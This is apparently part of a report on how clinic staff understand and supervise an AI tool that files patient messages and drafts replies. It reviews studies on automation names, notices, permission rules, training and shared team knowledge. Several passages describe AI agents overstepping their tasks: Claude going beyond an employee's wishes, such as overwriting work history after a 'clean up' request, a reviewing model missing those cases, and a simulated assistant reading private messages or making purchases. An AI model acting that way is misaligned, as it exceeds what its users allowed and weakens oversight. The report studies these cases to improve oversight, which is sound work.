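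Much of this depends on an experienced developer watching Claude Code and stopping it when it goes wrong. Nobody at the clinic is watching when the tool files a message, so if staff stopped approving drafts as they gained confidence, they couldn't make up for it by interrupting the tool more often. Software is also unusually easy to check, as Anthropic points out, because people can run it and see whether it works, but staff can't test a reply to a patient that way.

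### What the supplier can see

Anthropic also examined 998,481 single actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. Claude scored each action from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, and Anthropic treats the scores as comparative, not exact. Several of the most autonomous groups were background jobs like the clinic's. Monitoring email and alerting staff to urgent messages averaged 7.5 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. In a clinic, the risk from a missed message could be higher than that average.

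A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions. Anthropic warns that this is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Many records contained text written by a person, such as a message for the software to analyse, although no one was directing the work. The same error would be likely with the clinic's tool, since every message it handles comes from a patient. The opposite error is also possible, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. A supplier's records are therefore a poor guide to whether anyone at the clinic is overseeing the tool.

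The clinic's own log would show who pressed what, but not what they believed. Suppose it records that a nurse approved 49 of 50 drafts on Monday. She may have read every one. She may have thought that a doctor would check them again before they went out, or that "Approve" only saved the draft. The entries would be the same in each case. A developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did another. A log would show only an approval followed by an action, with nothing to mark it as a misunderstanding.

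Software that reads the record has the same difficulty. In a test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted, an earlier version of auto mode let about nine (17%) through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but treated something the employee had said as permission. For instance, it took a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the work's history, which the request had not mentioned. The model had the employee's messages and the agent's commands, which is about as much as any log would hold.

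Some log entries show that staff did not check the tool's work. A nurse who approves a long reply two seconds after it appears has not read it, and if no one has opened the list of filed messages for a month, no one is supervising the filing. But a draft that stays open for three minutes has not necessarily been read, because the nurse may have been answering the phone. To learn what staff believe the tool does, the clinic would have to ask them, perhaps by showing the question "What happens to this reply now?" after an occasional approval. It could then compare the answers with what the tool did. It would have to ask the new receptionist separately, because someone who has never used the tool doesn't appear in its log.

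## Experiments on names, descriptions and notices

Experiments can test how people's beliefs about a tool depend on what they are told, by giving similar people different information about the same system and comparing what they expect and do. This is hard to learn from logs, which don't record beliefs, or from interviews, which can't show what people would have believed after a different explanation. The best-known experiments on names and descriptions involve cars. Some of the experiments on notices and permission requests involve software that acts without being asked.

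### One car, two introductions

In 2019, 90 drivers near Washington, DC, learned to use a Cadillac that can steer, accelerate and brake by itself on certain highways. The driver may let go of the wheel but has to keep watching the road, because the car can't change lanes or swerve around an obstacle. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, hid the car's badges and the system's real name. They told half the drivers that the system was called "AutonoDrive" and the other half that it was called "DriveAssist".

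Each name came with a matching introduction in a booklet, a video or a live demonstration. The AutonoDrive version emphasized what the car could do and how relaxing that was, while the DriveAssist version emphasized the system's limits and the driver's responsibility. Some differences were small, such as one booklet calling it "extremely important" to pay attention and the other calling it "important". In the AutonoDrive video, the driver smiled with her hands behind her head, and the narrator hurried through the limitations in a flat voice.

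| Measure | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
|---|---|---|
| Expected the car to avoid a vehicle moving into its lane from alongside | 42% | 4% |
| More willing to eat while driving with the system than without it | 65% | 27% |
| More willing to hold a phone conversation on a hand-held phone | 45% | 13% |
| Share of the recorded driving time with both hands away from the wheel | 88% | 77% |
| Said after driving that the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 42% | 11% |

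Before the drive, 88 of the 90 participants picked the correct description of their role, which was to stay attentive and be ready to take over at any time. The AutonoDrive group understood this duty as well as the DriveAssist group, but had more confidence that the car would avoid a collision if they neglected it. This difference appeared in all eight questions about avoiding a collision. The results were less consistent across the 18 questions about ordinary driving, and in five of them slightly more of the DriveAssist group expected the car to cope. For example, 7 per cent of that group thought it could handle heavy rain, while nobody in the AutonoDrive group did.

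At the clinic, staff who had read an enthusiastic introduction to the tool might know that somebody must check the messages it files, but still assume that it would never file an urgent one. A quiz about their duties would not reveal this assumption.

The AutonoDrive booklet described the system as "self-driving", a term that Singer and Jenness's own report reserves for more advanced automation, although they say that neither version contained false information. Some of the answers also had simpler causes than the name or the overall tone. The DriveAssist booklet told drivers not to use a hand-held device, a warning missing from the matching passage in the AutonoDrive booklet. The AutonoDrive video showed the driver unscrewing a bottle with both hands and drinking, which may have made eating at the wheel seem normal.

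The drive lasted about 35 minutes and did little to correct mistaken beliefs. Before it, 27% of the DriveAssist group wrongly thought that the car would slow down for a tight curve if its set speed was too high. Afterwards 62% thought so, close to the AutonoDrive group's 67%. Drivers had met few situations that could prove them wrong, and Singer and Jenness suggest that a generally pleasant drive raised their opinion of everything the car might do. People using a background tool have even fewer chances to discover a mistake. After three months without noticing a problem, a nurse who had read a careful introduction might trust the filing as much as a colleague who had read an enthusiastic one.

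The evidence on dangerous behaviour is weaker. Near the halfway point, the system handed control back without advance notice. Twenty-three per cent of the AutonoDrive group and 6% of the DriveAssist group took more than five seconds to respond, but the main analysis used a four-second limit and found no reliable difference between the groups. A researcher sat beside each driver and often told slow drivers to take the wheel, so the result is weak evidence of what they would have done alone.

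### How much the name matters

This experiment changed the name, the wording, the pictures and the presenter's manner together, so it can't show how much the name contributed. *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* (Singer, Tefft and colleagues, 2024), a later journal article, can't show this either because it is based on the same 90 drivers and the same two packages.

The drivers' own opinion of the name is also of limited help. Many drivers in the AutonoDrive group thought the name oversold the system, yet the group as a whole still overestimated it. Singer and Jenness suggest that a name may influence even people who recognise it as misleading. That is possible, but most of the overconfidence may have come from the 58% of the group who did not say that the name oversold the system.

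A telephone survey comes closer to isolating the effect of the name. In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) asked 2,005 US drivers what they thought was safe to do while a driving system was operating. Each driver heard two of five real product names, chosen at random. According to SlashGear's *Car Assistance Tech Like Autopilot Is Misleading Says Study*, the interviewers did not name the carmakers or describe the technology. With "Autopilot", 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. "Autopilot" also had the highest share of drivers who thought each of the other behaviours in the survey was safe. The other four names differed less from one another.

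So a name can change expectations by itself, though this survey measured opinions and not driving. "Autopilot" was already famous in 2018, and some respondents were presumably thinking of what they had heard about Tesla's cars, so an unknown product with the same name might have produced a smaller effect.

A correct manual doesn't necessarily undo the effect of a misleading name. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety noted in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* that Tesla's manual clearly described Autopilot's steering as a hands-on feature, but that the message had not reached everybody. The same is likely at a clinic, where everyone may hear a tool's name in conversation but only a few people will open its documentation.

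A name such as "Inbox Autopilot" would therefore be a poor choice for the clinic's tool. "Inbox Assist" sounds safer but leaves out the filing, and could suggest that a person does it with some help. "Message filing and draft replies" is dull, but it makes clear to the new receptionist that software files messages. Any usable name would be too short to also explain that drafts go out without approval when more than 100 messages are unread.

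### Telling people the level or telling them their job

An experiment at Germany's Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute gives some reason to doubt that staff would do better if a tool's name or label stated its level of automation. In *Supporting Users’ Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, Czupi and Shi (2025) showed 37 of the institute's employees, none from its automotive engineering division, short videos of dashboard displays for seven driving systems. The systems ranged from cruise control to remote driving by a person outside the car.

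One group saw English marketing-style names such as "Premium Cruise" and "Ultimate Pilot". The other saw descriptive German names, which translate as "Assisted Mode", "Automated Mode" and so on. For five of the seven systems, this group also saw a short reminder of the person's role just after the system started. The reminder for the two assisted modes was "Please supervise and correct".

The group with descriptive names and reminders answered 73% of the questions about their role correctly, compared with 50% in the other group. They were also better at identifying who was driving (68% against 53%) and what they could do (68% against 51%). Six of the 19 people in this group put all seven names in the correct order of automation, while none of the 18 in the other group did.

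The two figures aren't comparable, because one wrong placement makes the whole order wrong, while the 73% is an average over separate questions. We therefore can't conclude from them that people understood their duty but not the level. If someone had a 73% chance of getting each of seven independent questions right, their chance of getting all seven right would be only 0.73⁷, or about 11%. By that standard, six out of 19 (about 32%) is quite good.

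Fifteen of the 19 participants could put the systems' *icons* in the right order, so most of them had some grasp of the levels but became confused when they had only the names. "Automated Mode" and "Autonomous Mode", for example, are different levels with very similar names. A clinic that labelled one function "automated" and another "autonomous" would risk the same confusion.

A level of automation is defined relative to the other levels, so naming it helps only people who know the scale. A nurse who has never heard of levels can still follow the instruction "Read each draft before you approve it, because nobody checks it afterwards". The right instruction also depends on the reader. A supervisor might need "Read 12 of the filed messages by noon", even though the filing is equally automated for both of them.

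Such a sentence has to be concrete. Czupi and Shi also asked which activities, such as taking a nap or watching a film, each system allowed. The reminders made no reliable difference to these answers, with 53% correct against 44%. "You may disengage, remain available for takeover" doesn't make clear whether a driver may nap. Czupi and Shi cite a 2022 study by Tinga and colleagues in which a display of required and permitted tasks gave drivers a clearer idea of what they could do, although a display of the system's reliability was easier to understand and use.

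The reminders and names seemed to help most with a system that steers while the driver's hands are off the wheel but leaves the driver responsible. Czupi and Shi suggest that lay people find this combination counterintuitive. If that is right, a reminder is most useful where a system's appearance misleads people about their job. At the clinic, it would be most useful for the filing, because the drafts waiting on screen make it look as though everything waits for a person.

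The AutonoDrive group knew they had to stay attentive, but many didn't know which dangers they would have to handle themselves. The clinic's notice should therefore state the tool's limits as well as people's duties, for example "It may file an urgent message by mistake".

This was a small pretest for a later on-road study. The names and reminders again changed together, and more than half of the group that saw the reminders said they relied on them when answering, so the names alone might have had much less effect. Both groups had also first read the institute's explanation of user roles, and few car buyers, and even fewer receptionists, would have read such an explanation.

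### What carries over from cars

The results on introductions apply fairly well to a clinic. The AutonoDrive group formed most of its wrong expectations from a booklet, a video or a demonstration, before using the car. Clinic staff will also first hear of the message tool through an announcement or a colleague, and many will never learn more. The finding that a good experience can strengthen a wrong belief should also apply, since the tool does most of its filing where nobody can see a mistake. The percentages, however, shouldn't be applied to a clinic.

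Reminders carry over to the clinic less easily. In the German videos, the message appeared when the driver had just switched a system on and was looking at the display. Nobody switches the clinic's tool on each morning, and the nurse may be with a patient when it starts sending drafts by itself. Her reminder has to be somewhere she will look anyway, such as beside the "Approve" button or at the top of the inbox, and stay there until she comes back.

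A driver also has sole, continuous responsibility and will probably be hurt if something goes wrong. At the clinic, several people share occasional duties, and the patient bears most of the harm. Telling people to "stay attentive" is sensible in a car, but at the clinic everyone would assume that somebody else was checking.

### An assistant with a visible cursor

Software can announce itself while it works. Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, built a coding assistant that offers help, or edits the code, without waiting for a request. Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small programs, using a different version of the assistant for each:

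- One version responded only when the student asked for help.
- A hidden version acted unprompted but gave no sign of where it was working.
- A visible version acted unprompted, showed its own moving cursor and a bubble stating its intention, and let students attach conversations to particular lines of code.

On a seven-point scale, students rated their awareness of the assistant's actions at 6.56 for the version that waited, 4.17 for the hidden one and 5.44 for the visible one. Ratings for disruption were 1.56, 4.61 and 3.78. One student found working with the hidden version chaotic because nothing showed which part of the code it had changed.

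Pu and colleagues conclude that visible presence improved awareness and reduced disruption. The average differences are in that direction, but neither difference between the hidden and visible versions was statistically reliable, and the visible version also organised its conversations differently. The ratings are stronger evidence that acting unprompted had drawbacks. Students found both unprompted versions more disruptive than the one that waited, and they were less aware of what the hidden one was doing. Some students also found the visible cursor distracting or thought it took up too much of the screen.

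A moving cursor works because the student and the assistant are in the same file at the same time. The clinic's tool files messages in a folder that nobody has open, so the nearest equivalent is a lasting label on the message, such as "Filed by the message tool, 9.14". A nurse who later opens the patient's record would then know that a colleague may not have read the message.

### Rules written in advance

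Staff could avoid most notices if they decided beforehand what the tool may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this idea in August 2026 with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an imaginary assistant through one simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks ("overreach"), for example by reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

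Some participants approved or refused each action. Others saw only the actions that an AI model passed on to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. The rest began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| How permission worked | People | Requests per person | Overreach blocked | Average time per person |
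|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person decided on every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| An AI model passed on some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The person's own rules applied | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The rules cut the number of requests but gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking about every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between the rules and AI review was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The time saved by writing rules was not statistically significant either.

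Of the 140 rules people wrote, 114 were "ask" rules, which only postponed the decision. When the requests came, these people approved 133 of 199 cases of overreach (67%), compared with 40% among people who decided on every action. Only 15 actions ran automatically because of an "allow" rule.

Part of that difference in approval arises because people who objected strongly to an action could have chosen "never", and so would not have been asked to approve it. But that can't explain the weaker protection overall, because the 39.6% also counts everything that "never" blocked. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt that the assistant was already under control. Yan did not collect their reasons, so this is a guess.

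"Overreach" does not always mean harm. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome, and all 31 rule-writers who received that request approved it. Reading private messages is a better test, because no task required it and choosing "never" would not have interfered with any of them. Yet 23 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask" for private information, and 17 of those 23 then let the assistant read the messages. People may have been less cautious than they would be with their own bank account, because no real privacy or money was at stake.

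"Ask" is even riskier when one person writes the rule and another answers the request. Suppose the clinic's manager chooses "ask" for replies that mention medication, expecting the nurse to catch mistakes. The nurse may approve them on the assumption that the manager has already decided such replies are acceptable. The phrase "asks for approval" leaves out who answers each request and what that person must check, so the tool's description should include both.

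Software can also misapply the rules. Yan separately tested an AI program that reads the description of each function an assistant can use and decides which rule covers it. On a deliberately difficult test set, a "never" rule missed 14% of the functions it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced misses only to 11% and raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. A notice reading "This tool never deletes messages" would be wrong if the rule had missed a function that deletes them.

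### How many notices, and when

The people who received the most requests in this experiment blocked the most overreach, but that doesn't show that more notices would help in daily work. The experiment took about 11 minutes and seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so staying alert was probably easy. People in that group approved about 73% of all requests, well below the 93% and 97% that Anthropic reports for Claude Code. At the clinic, only one filing in several hundred might be wrong, and by the second month a nurse would probably approve requests without looking.

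Each decision also took about eight seconds in the simulation. At that speed, answering a request for each of the clinic's 120 filed messages would take one person 16 minutes a day, or 80 minutes in total if five people each received every request. The actual time would be longer, because reading a real message takes longer than reading a one-line description.

Better timing can reduce disruption. Pu and colleagues classified 53% of the coding assistant's 398 interventions as leading to useful engagement, 12% as disruptive and 35% as ignored or unnoticed. Interventions generally worked best at the end of a piece of work. For example, students engaged with about two-thirds of the interventions that came after they had run the program.

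A well-timed notice still has to contain something worth reading. Students ignored about half of the messages they received after finishing a block of code, although that should also have been a good moment for a message. Many of these messages only acknowledged that the block was finished and asked whether the student wanted more help.

Waiting for the student to stop typing worked badly, because people who stop typing are often thinking hard. A clinic tool that waited for a pause in typing would tend to interrupt a nurse in the middle of a difficult message. It would do better to wait until she had sent a reply or closed a patient's record.

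The assistant used a GPT-4 model from 2023, and a current model would presumably make fewer useless suggestions. That might lower the 12%, but a more capable assistant also makes more changes that people must track.

Some notices can't wait for a convenient moment. A request for permission to send a message has to come before the message goes out. If the tool starts sending drafts without approval, staff need to know at once, and the notice has to stay up for anyone who was away. Notices about routine filing can wait, because staff can still move a message back hours later if somebody checks the list. Feng, Xiao and Shen's principle of protective visibility helps to decide what people must be able to see, but it doesn't imply that they must see it immediately.

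Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. That is level 6 on the ten-level scale, and it protects people only if they are watching. At the clinic, nobody would usually be in the room during a ten-second countdown. A named nurse would have a real chance to object if the tool held routine replies until she had looked through them at eleven and at three. This would work only if patients could wait and the tool kept anything urgent out of the batch.

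The clinic could reasonably start with one summary at the beginning of each shift, a permanent mark on every message the tool files, and an immediate notice when the tool changes mode or stops. A separate program should send the notice that the tool has stopped, because the tool can't send it after a crash. None of these experiments tested such an arrangement over months of ordinary work. The clinic could test it by planting a few harmless misfiled messages each month and counting how many of them staff find. If the count falls, the clinic could change the number or timing of the notices.

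## Experiments on training and manuals

A notice reading "New drafts are going out without approval" means little to a nurse who doesn't know that drafts normally need approval. Training can teach staff this, and so can a manual if they read it. Nearly all the experiments on such training and manuals involve cars. Most measure what people know after a lesson, and some also measure their behavior, which doesn't always improve when their knowledge does.

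### Noticing what is missing

*Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation interface usability* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could read the dashboard of a Mercedes-Benz that steers within its lane and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Eighty people watched videos filmed from the driver's viewpoint and answered questions about each one. Half saw a simple display and half a complex one. Half of the participants also received a short orientation to the display beforehand.

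Lane centering, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane, pauses when the cameras can't see the road markings, and the lane lines may then vanish from the display. Participants who had the orientation were better at recognising that lane centering had paused and at understanding why. But IIHS, the insurers' institute behind the study, reported that even trained participants often couldn't explain the pause.

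Neither the orientation nor the type of display helped people understand the behavior of the cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the vehicle ahead. Almost everyone could already tell when it had changed speed or detected a vehicle, so the orientation had little to add. But most people, with or without the orientation, struggled to understand what was happening when the cruise control had not detected a vehicle that was still out of range.

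Mueller and colleagues conclude that basic training helps people detect notifications that may require them to act, but not those that show a persistent status. The undetected vehicle doesn't fit this distinction very well, because the driver may have to brake for it. Another possible explanation is that a trained person can watch for lane lines to disappear from the display, but no icon disappears when the car has never detected the vehicle.

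With a silent tool, people are often in that second position. If the clinic's tool files an urgent message, the message never appears among those waiting for staff. After a good orientation, the nurse might notice that the words "Drafts wait for approval" had gone from the top of the inbox, but she probably wouldn't notice that a message she had never seen was missing. To catch such messages, the clinic needs something visible, such as a running count of filed messages, and a person whose job is to open some of them.

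In the study, both the orientation and the display affected which parts of the dashboard people relied on, and those who relied on the right parts answered more accurately. Clinic staff may judge the tool by the length of the inbox, which is a poor guide to how it is working, so a lesson could simply show them where to find the tool's status and its list of filed messages.

### Knowing more without deciding better

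*Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) describes two experiments run for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity. In the first, 60 people learned about three systems: cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, lane keeping that steers the car back if it drifts, and a highway system that combines speed control with continuous steering.

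All three groups of 20 watched a video about what the systems do, how to switch them on and off, and where they stop working reliably. For one group, the video also warned about driver problems such as distraction and trusting the system too much. Another group got feedback on a knowledge test they took before the video. They saw the correct answers and discussed their mistakes with a researcher. Everybody took the same test before and after training, and their scores rose by these amounts, in percentage points:

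| Training | Cruise control | Lane keeping | Highway system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic video | 11.9 | 5.7 | 15.0 |
| Video with driver problems | 10.8 | 10.2 | 11.7 |
| Basic video and feedback | 29.2 | 12.4 | 15.8 |

The feedback group did best, but most of its advantage was in cruise control, where it had started lowest. Before training, it scored 62% on cruise control, against 70% and 75% for the other groups. After training, it scored 91%, against 82% and 86%. It had also seen the answers to questions that were repeated in the second test, so some of its members may have remembered the answers without understanding the system any better.

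Participants then drove in a simulator and had to switch a system off when they thought it had reached its limits. Between 68% and 72% of decisions were correct in each group, and the kind of training made no reliable difference. Drivers who had heard about driver problems kept a steadier position in the lane than the feedback group, so that lesson may have made people a little more careful, even though feedback did more for test scores.

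Decisions depended much more on the situation. Drivers were right 98% of the time in heavy traffic, where the danger was obvious, but only 43% of the time in a dark tunnel and 48% where the lane lines had faded. The simulated systems kept working in all these conditions, and a few participants said afterwards that they had left a system on because they saw nothing wrong with it, which is understandable. A nurse who knows that the tool can misfile an urgent message is in much the same position every day, because she would have to check while everything looked fine. A fixed task, such as reading 12 filed messages by noon, doesn't depend on her noticing a problem first.

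The second experiment, with 60 other people, made two comparisons: training by video or in a real car, and watching a demonstration or practising. Average scores rose by about 14 points in each of the four groups. Training in the car did better than video training only after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, including what people already knew. Again, no method led to reliably better decisions. Across all groups, 372 of 540 decisions (69%) were correct.

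A correct decision could still come too late. In this experiment's heavy-traffic scenario, the cruise control actually failed, and 54 of the 60 drivers made the correct decision. Eight drivers crashed, so at least two of those who crashed had decided correctly. At the clinic, a nurse who doesn't find a misfiled message about chest pain until the next morning has also made the right decision too late.

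Every driver in both experiments had some training before using the simulator, so the results can't show whether training improves decisions compared with no training.

### Manuals, tutorials and a tutor in the car

*Should I take over?* (Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues, 2019) tested whether information about a partially automated car helps people decide when to take control. Half of the 28 participants received specific information about the car's functions and limits, of the kind found in an owner's manual, and half received none. All of them then watched videos in a simulator of the car driving through a city, and pressed a button when they felt the car could no longer handle the situation. Overall, the information did not appear to help them decide correctly. This result gives no support to the idea that emailing the manual to a clinic's staff is enough, though an experiment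 this small could have missed a modest benefit.

A manual may be better at teaching people to operate a system than at teaching them when to distrust it. Forster, Hergeth and colleagues (2019), in *User Education in Automated Driving*, compared an owner's manual, an interactive tutorial and basic information only. Drivers then switched a simulated car between manual driving and two levels of automation. At the lower level the driver must keep supervising, while at the higher one the car drives itself and the driver has to be ready to take over when it asks. The ratings below run from 1 (no problem) to 5 (the driver needed the experimenter's help), so lower is better:

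| Switch | Basic information | Manual | Tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving to lower level | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Manual driving to higher level | 3.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Lower level to higher level | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Higher level to lower level | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

The tutorial group found it easier to move from the lower level to the higher one, while the manual group did better at going straight to the higher level. The second result is odd, because three of the tutorial's seven questions were about that switch. The two groups' uncertainty ranges overlap slightly in both cases, so the experiment doesn't clearly show whether the manual or the tutorial works better.

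Neither method helped with switching back to a lower level of automation. This matters for the clinic, where it is easy to teach staff that the tool starts sending drafts when more than 100 messages are unread but forget to teach them when it stops. In a follow-up, *What and how to tell beforehand*, Forster, Hergeth and colleagues (2020) found that drivers who had received some education formed more accurate mental models, but that their first attempts at using the system depended on the kind of education.

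Teaching people while they use the automation might work better. *Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor* (Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues, 2020) compared 19 people given a ten-minute brochure with 19 given a digital tutor. The tutor explained each system aloud on an empty stretch of simulated road, reminded drivers of the system's limits as a relevant situation approached, and gave feedback afterwards. It never told drivers whether to switch the automation off.

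In the first session, brochure readers left the automation on when it was unsafe in 27 of 95 cases, compared with 13 of 95 for drivers with the tutor. Some of that benefit probably came from the tutor's reminders, which it was still giving during the session. Eleven people from each group came back two weeks later and drove without the tutor. The tutored drivers wrongly relied on the automation in 2 of 44 cases, compared with 6 of 44 for the brochure group. However, they also took over needlessly in 15 of 44 cases, compared with 7 of 44 for the brochure group. Too much caution wastes time at the clinic too, because a nurse who rereads all 120 filed messages every day is repeating the tool's work.

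Boelhouwer and colleagues left a knowledge test out of the tutor experiment because, in their earlier work, a good score had not predicted how people used the automation. That earlier finding agrees with Zhang and colleagues' results, but at least one study is an exception. In Feinauer's simulator study with 65 people, instruction with game-like elements improved people's reliance on the automation as well as their mental models.

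The tutor and the game-like instruction suggest that training can change what people do. It is still unclear whether making decisions and seeing how they turn out is what helps, since Zhang and colleagues' practice groups decided no better than those who had only watched. If it does help, that is also a reason to have pilots practise MCAS failures in a simulator. For the clinic, practice on realistic messages is reasonable to try, and it would also reveal what staff believe.

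### Getting people to take the lessons

Training also has to reach people, and a companion study that the AAA Foundation published the same month, May 2025, examined whether it does. For *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems*, Greatbatch, Young and colleagues (2025) asked 61 people to drive an electric Ford along a 107-mile route, supposedly to try out a prototype. Training materials were in the car, but nobody told the drivers to use them.

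Everyone had a flip-book on the passenger seat. Thirty people could also watch a video on the car's screen while parked. The other 31 could play six short spoken lessons while driving, which the car offered at preset places where the researchers expected light traffic. Afterwards, 87% of those offered the spoken lessons said they had used them, compared with 63% for the video and 56% for the flip-book. Recordings from the car showed that 25 of the 31 drivers (81%) played five or six lessons, while five played none.

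Format may not be the main reason for the difference, because the car offered each spoken lesson to the driver, while the video group had to remember to watch a video before they set off or when they stopped. When the flip-book is included, 94% of the lesson group and 83% of the video group used some kind of training, and that difference was not statistically significant.

Greatbatch and colleagues did not test learning, so we can't tell from their results whether the popular lessons were also the effective ones. Drivers may also have played lessons without listening, since the researchers judged them to be attentive on only 40 of the 54 occasions when they played one. Similarly, if a clinic's training records listed only who had reached the last slide, they would not show who had paid attention or learned the material.

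The clinic could borrow the idea of offering a lesson at a suitable moment. When someone first opens a record containing a message labelled "Filed by the message tool", the software could wait until they have finished with the record and then offer a one-minute explanation. Staff who never open such a record would miss the explanation, so the new receptionist should also get it on her first day.

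Without training, people mostly learn by trial and error, as car owners told Greatbatch and colleagues in focus groups. AAA reported in *When It Comes to New Vehicle Technology, Practice Doesn’t Make Perfect* (2022) that owners understood their car's driving assistance better after six months, but still had gaps compared with people who had received a brief, intensive hands-on session. A small group of owners had also become overconfident.

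### Agreeing and being right

All these experiments tested people individually, but a clinic's staff also need compatible ideas about the tool. Psychologists who study this call the organised knowledge that team members share about their work a "team mental model". They measure its similarity, which is how far the members agree with one another, and its accuracy, which is how far they agree with an expert or some other standard. Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, quote earlier researchers' statement that "Similarity does not equal quality", meaning that members can agree with one another and still be wrong.

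Lim and Klein studied 71 newly formed combat teams in the Singapore army, each with seven or eight soldiers and a leader. They gave every member 14 statements about equipment and tasks, such as whether members could do one another's jobs, and asked them to rate how closely related the statements in each of the 91 possible pairs were, from 1 to 7. A second set of 14 statements covered how the team worked together, including trust and communication. The researchers calculated similarity scores by comparing soldiers' ratings with one another, and accuracy scores by comparing them with the ratings of three experienced captains.

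Three weeks later, assessors rated each team on six military tasks. Teams did better when their members thought alike about the tasks, and also when they thought alike about working together. Accuracy also predicted performance. The three earlier studies of accuracy that Lim and Klein discuss had disagreed. One found that accuracy helped, another found no reliable link, and the third found that accuracy made no difference by itself but that teams did best when their members shared a good model of how to work together.

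The wider literature supports a link between shared knowledge and teamwork. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (2010) combined 65 studies and found a strong positive relationship between what teams know collectively and how they work together. But DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, say that differences in how researchers measure shared mental models have held the field back. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) add that an earlier review found more than 50 terms for the various things researchers were measuring.

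Soldiers who train together every day also differ greatly from a clinic's staff, who work different shifts and may hardly meet. The distinction between agreement and accuracy is more likely to apply to a clinic than the size of any effect is. The clinic's task is easier in one respect, because it can find out what the tool does by running it and doesn't need captains to supply the right answers.

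### Predicting ten messages

Suppose six of the clinic's staff each get the same ten invented messages and predict, without conferring, what the tool will do with each. They choose from four answers: the tool files the message, drafts a reply and holds it, drafts a reply and sends it, or leaves the message in the inbox. IT staff have already run the messages through a test copy of the tool to get the correct answers. The unread count includes the new message.

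| Message | Unread | What the tool does | What staff predict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Thank-you note | 40 | Files | All six: files | Agreed, right |
| 2. Supplier's newsletter | 40 | Files | All six: files | Agreed, right |
| 3. Request to move an appointment | 60 | Holds a draft | All six: holds | Agreed, right |
| 4. Question about opening hours | 60 | Holds a draft | All six: holds | Agreed, right |
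| 5. Complaint about a long wait | 60 | Leaves | All six: leaves | Agreed, right |
| 6. Question about a test result | 60 | Leaves | All six: leaves | Agreed, right |
| 7. Request to move an appointment | 101 | Sends a reply | All six: holds | Agreed, wrong |
| 8. Question about opening hours | 140 | Sends a reply | All six: holds | Agreed, wrong |
| 9. Thank-you note that mentions chest pain | 40 | Files | All six: leaves | Agreed, wrong |
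| 10. Thank-you note, while the tool is stopped | 40 | Leaves | Four: files; two: leaves | Split |

The six agree on nine messages out of ten, so agreement is 90%. They are all correct on six of the ten, so their accuracy as a team is 60%. A manager who looked only at agreement would think the training had gone well.

A larger team will rarely be unanimous, so it may be better to count the pairs of people who agree. Six people make 15 pairs, and all 15 agree on each of the first nine messages. On the tenth, the four who chose "files" make six agreeing pairs and the other two make one, for a total of seven. Agreement by pairs is (9 × 15 + 7) ÷ 150, or about 95%. Individual accuracy is 38 correct answers out of 60, or 63%. Both figures are slightly higher than the simple ones, but the gap between agreement and accuracy is just as clear.

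The clinic shouldn't treat 60% as the share of a normal day's messages that staff understand, because somebody picked these ten partly for being awkward, and most real messages are easier to predict. The individual rows are more useful than the total.

Messages 7, 8 and 9 are the first to reteach, because nobody in the room would have corrected anybody else. Messages 7 and 8 share a cause, the 100-message rule, so one explanation should cover both. For message 9, the cause is that staff think the tool notices symptoms wherever they appear. The best lesson is probably to show them the message and where it went.

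Showing them is not enough, however, because some wrong predictions are sensible ideas of what the tool ought to do. Filing a message about chest pain is unsafe, even if staff can predict that the tool will do it. The manager should take message 9 to the supplier and ask whether the clinic wants the 100-message rule at all.

The two people who answered message 10 correctly could explain their reasoning to the other four. Those two may have been on duty when the tool last stopped. The clinic should also check each person's answers separately, since a team score may not show that a new receptionist guessed every answer.

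One more question, "Who checks this?", would cover the other half of what Lim and Klein measured. All six might correctly predict that the tool files the thank-you note, but if three say the supervisor checks the filing, two say the nurse on duty does, and one says nobody does, the filing could go unchecked.

A retest should use new messages of the same kinds, so that people can't repeat remembered answers, as Zhang and colleagues' feedback group could. The correct answers should also take into account that the AI may not sort the same message the same way every time. If the tool files message 9 in three runs out of ten, the test should ask whether it *might* file such a message, and the correct answer is yes.

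This exercise is adapted from the research, and nobody has shown that a clinic with better scores catches more mistakes. The car experiments give good reason to doubt that prediction alone is enough. The clinic could compare the scores with how many deliberately misfiled messages staff find in the following month.

### After an update

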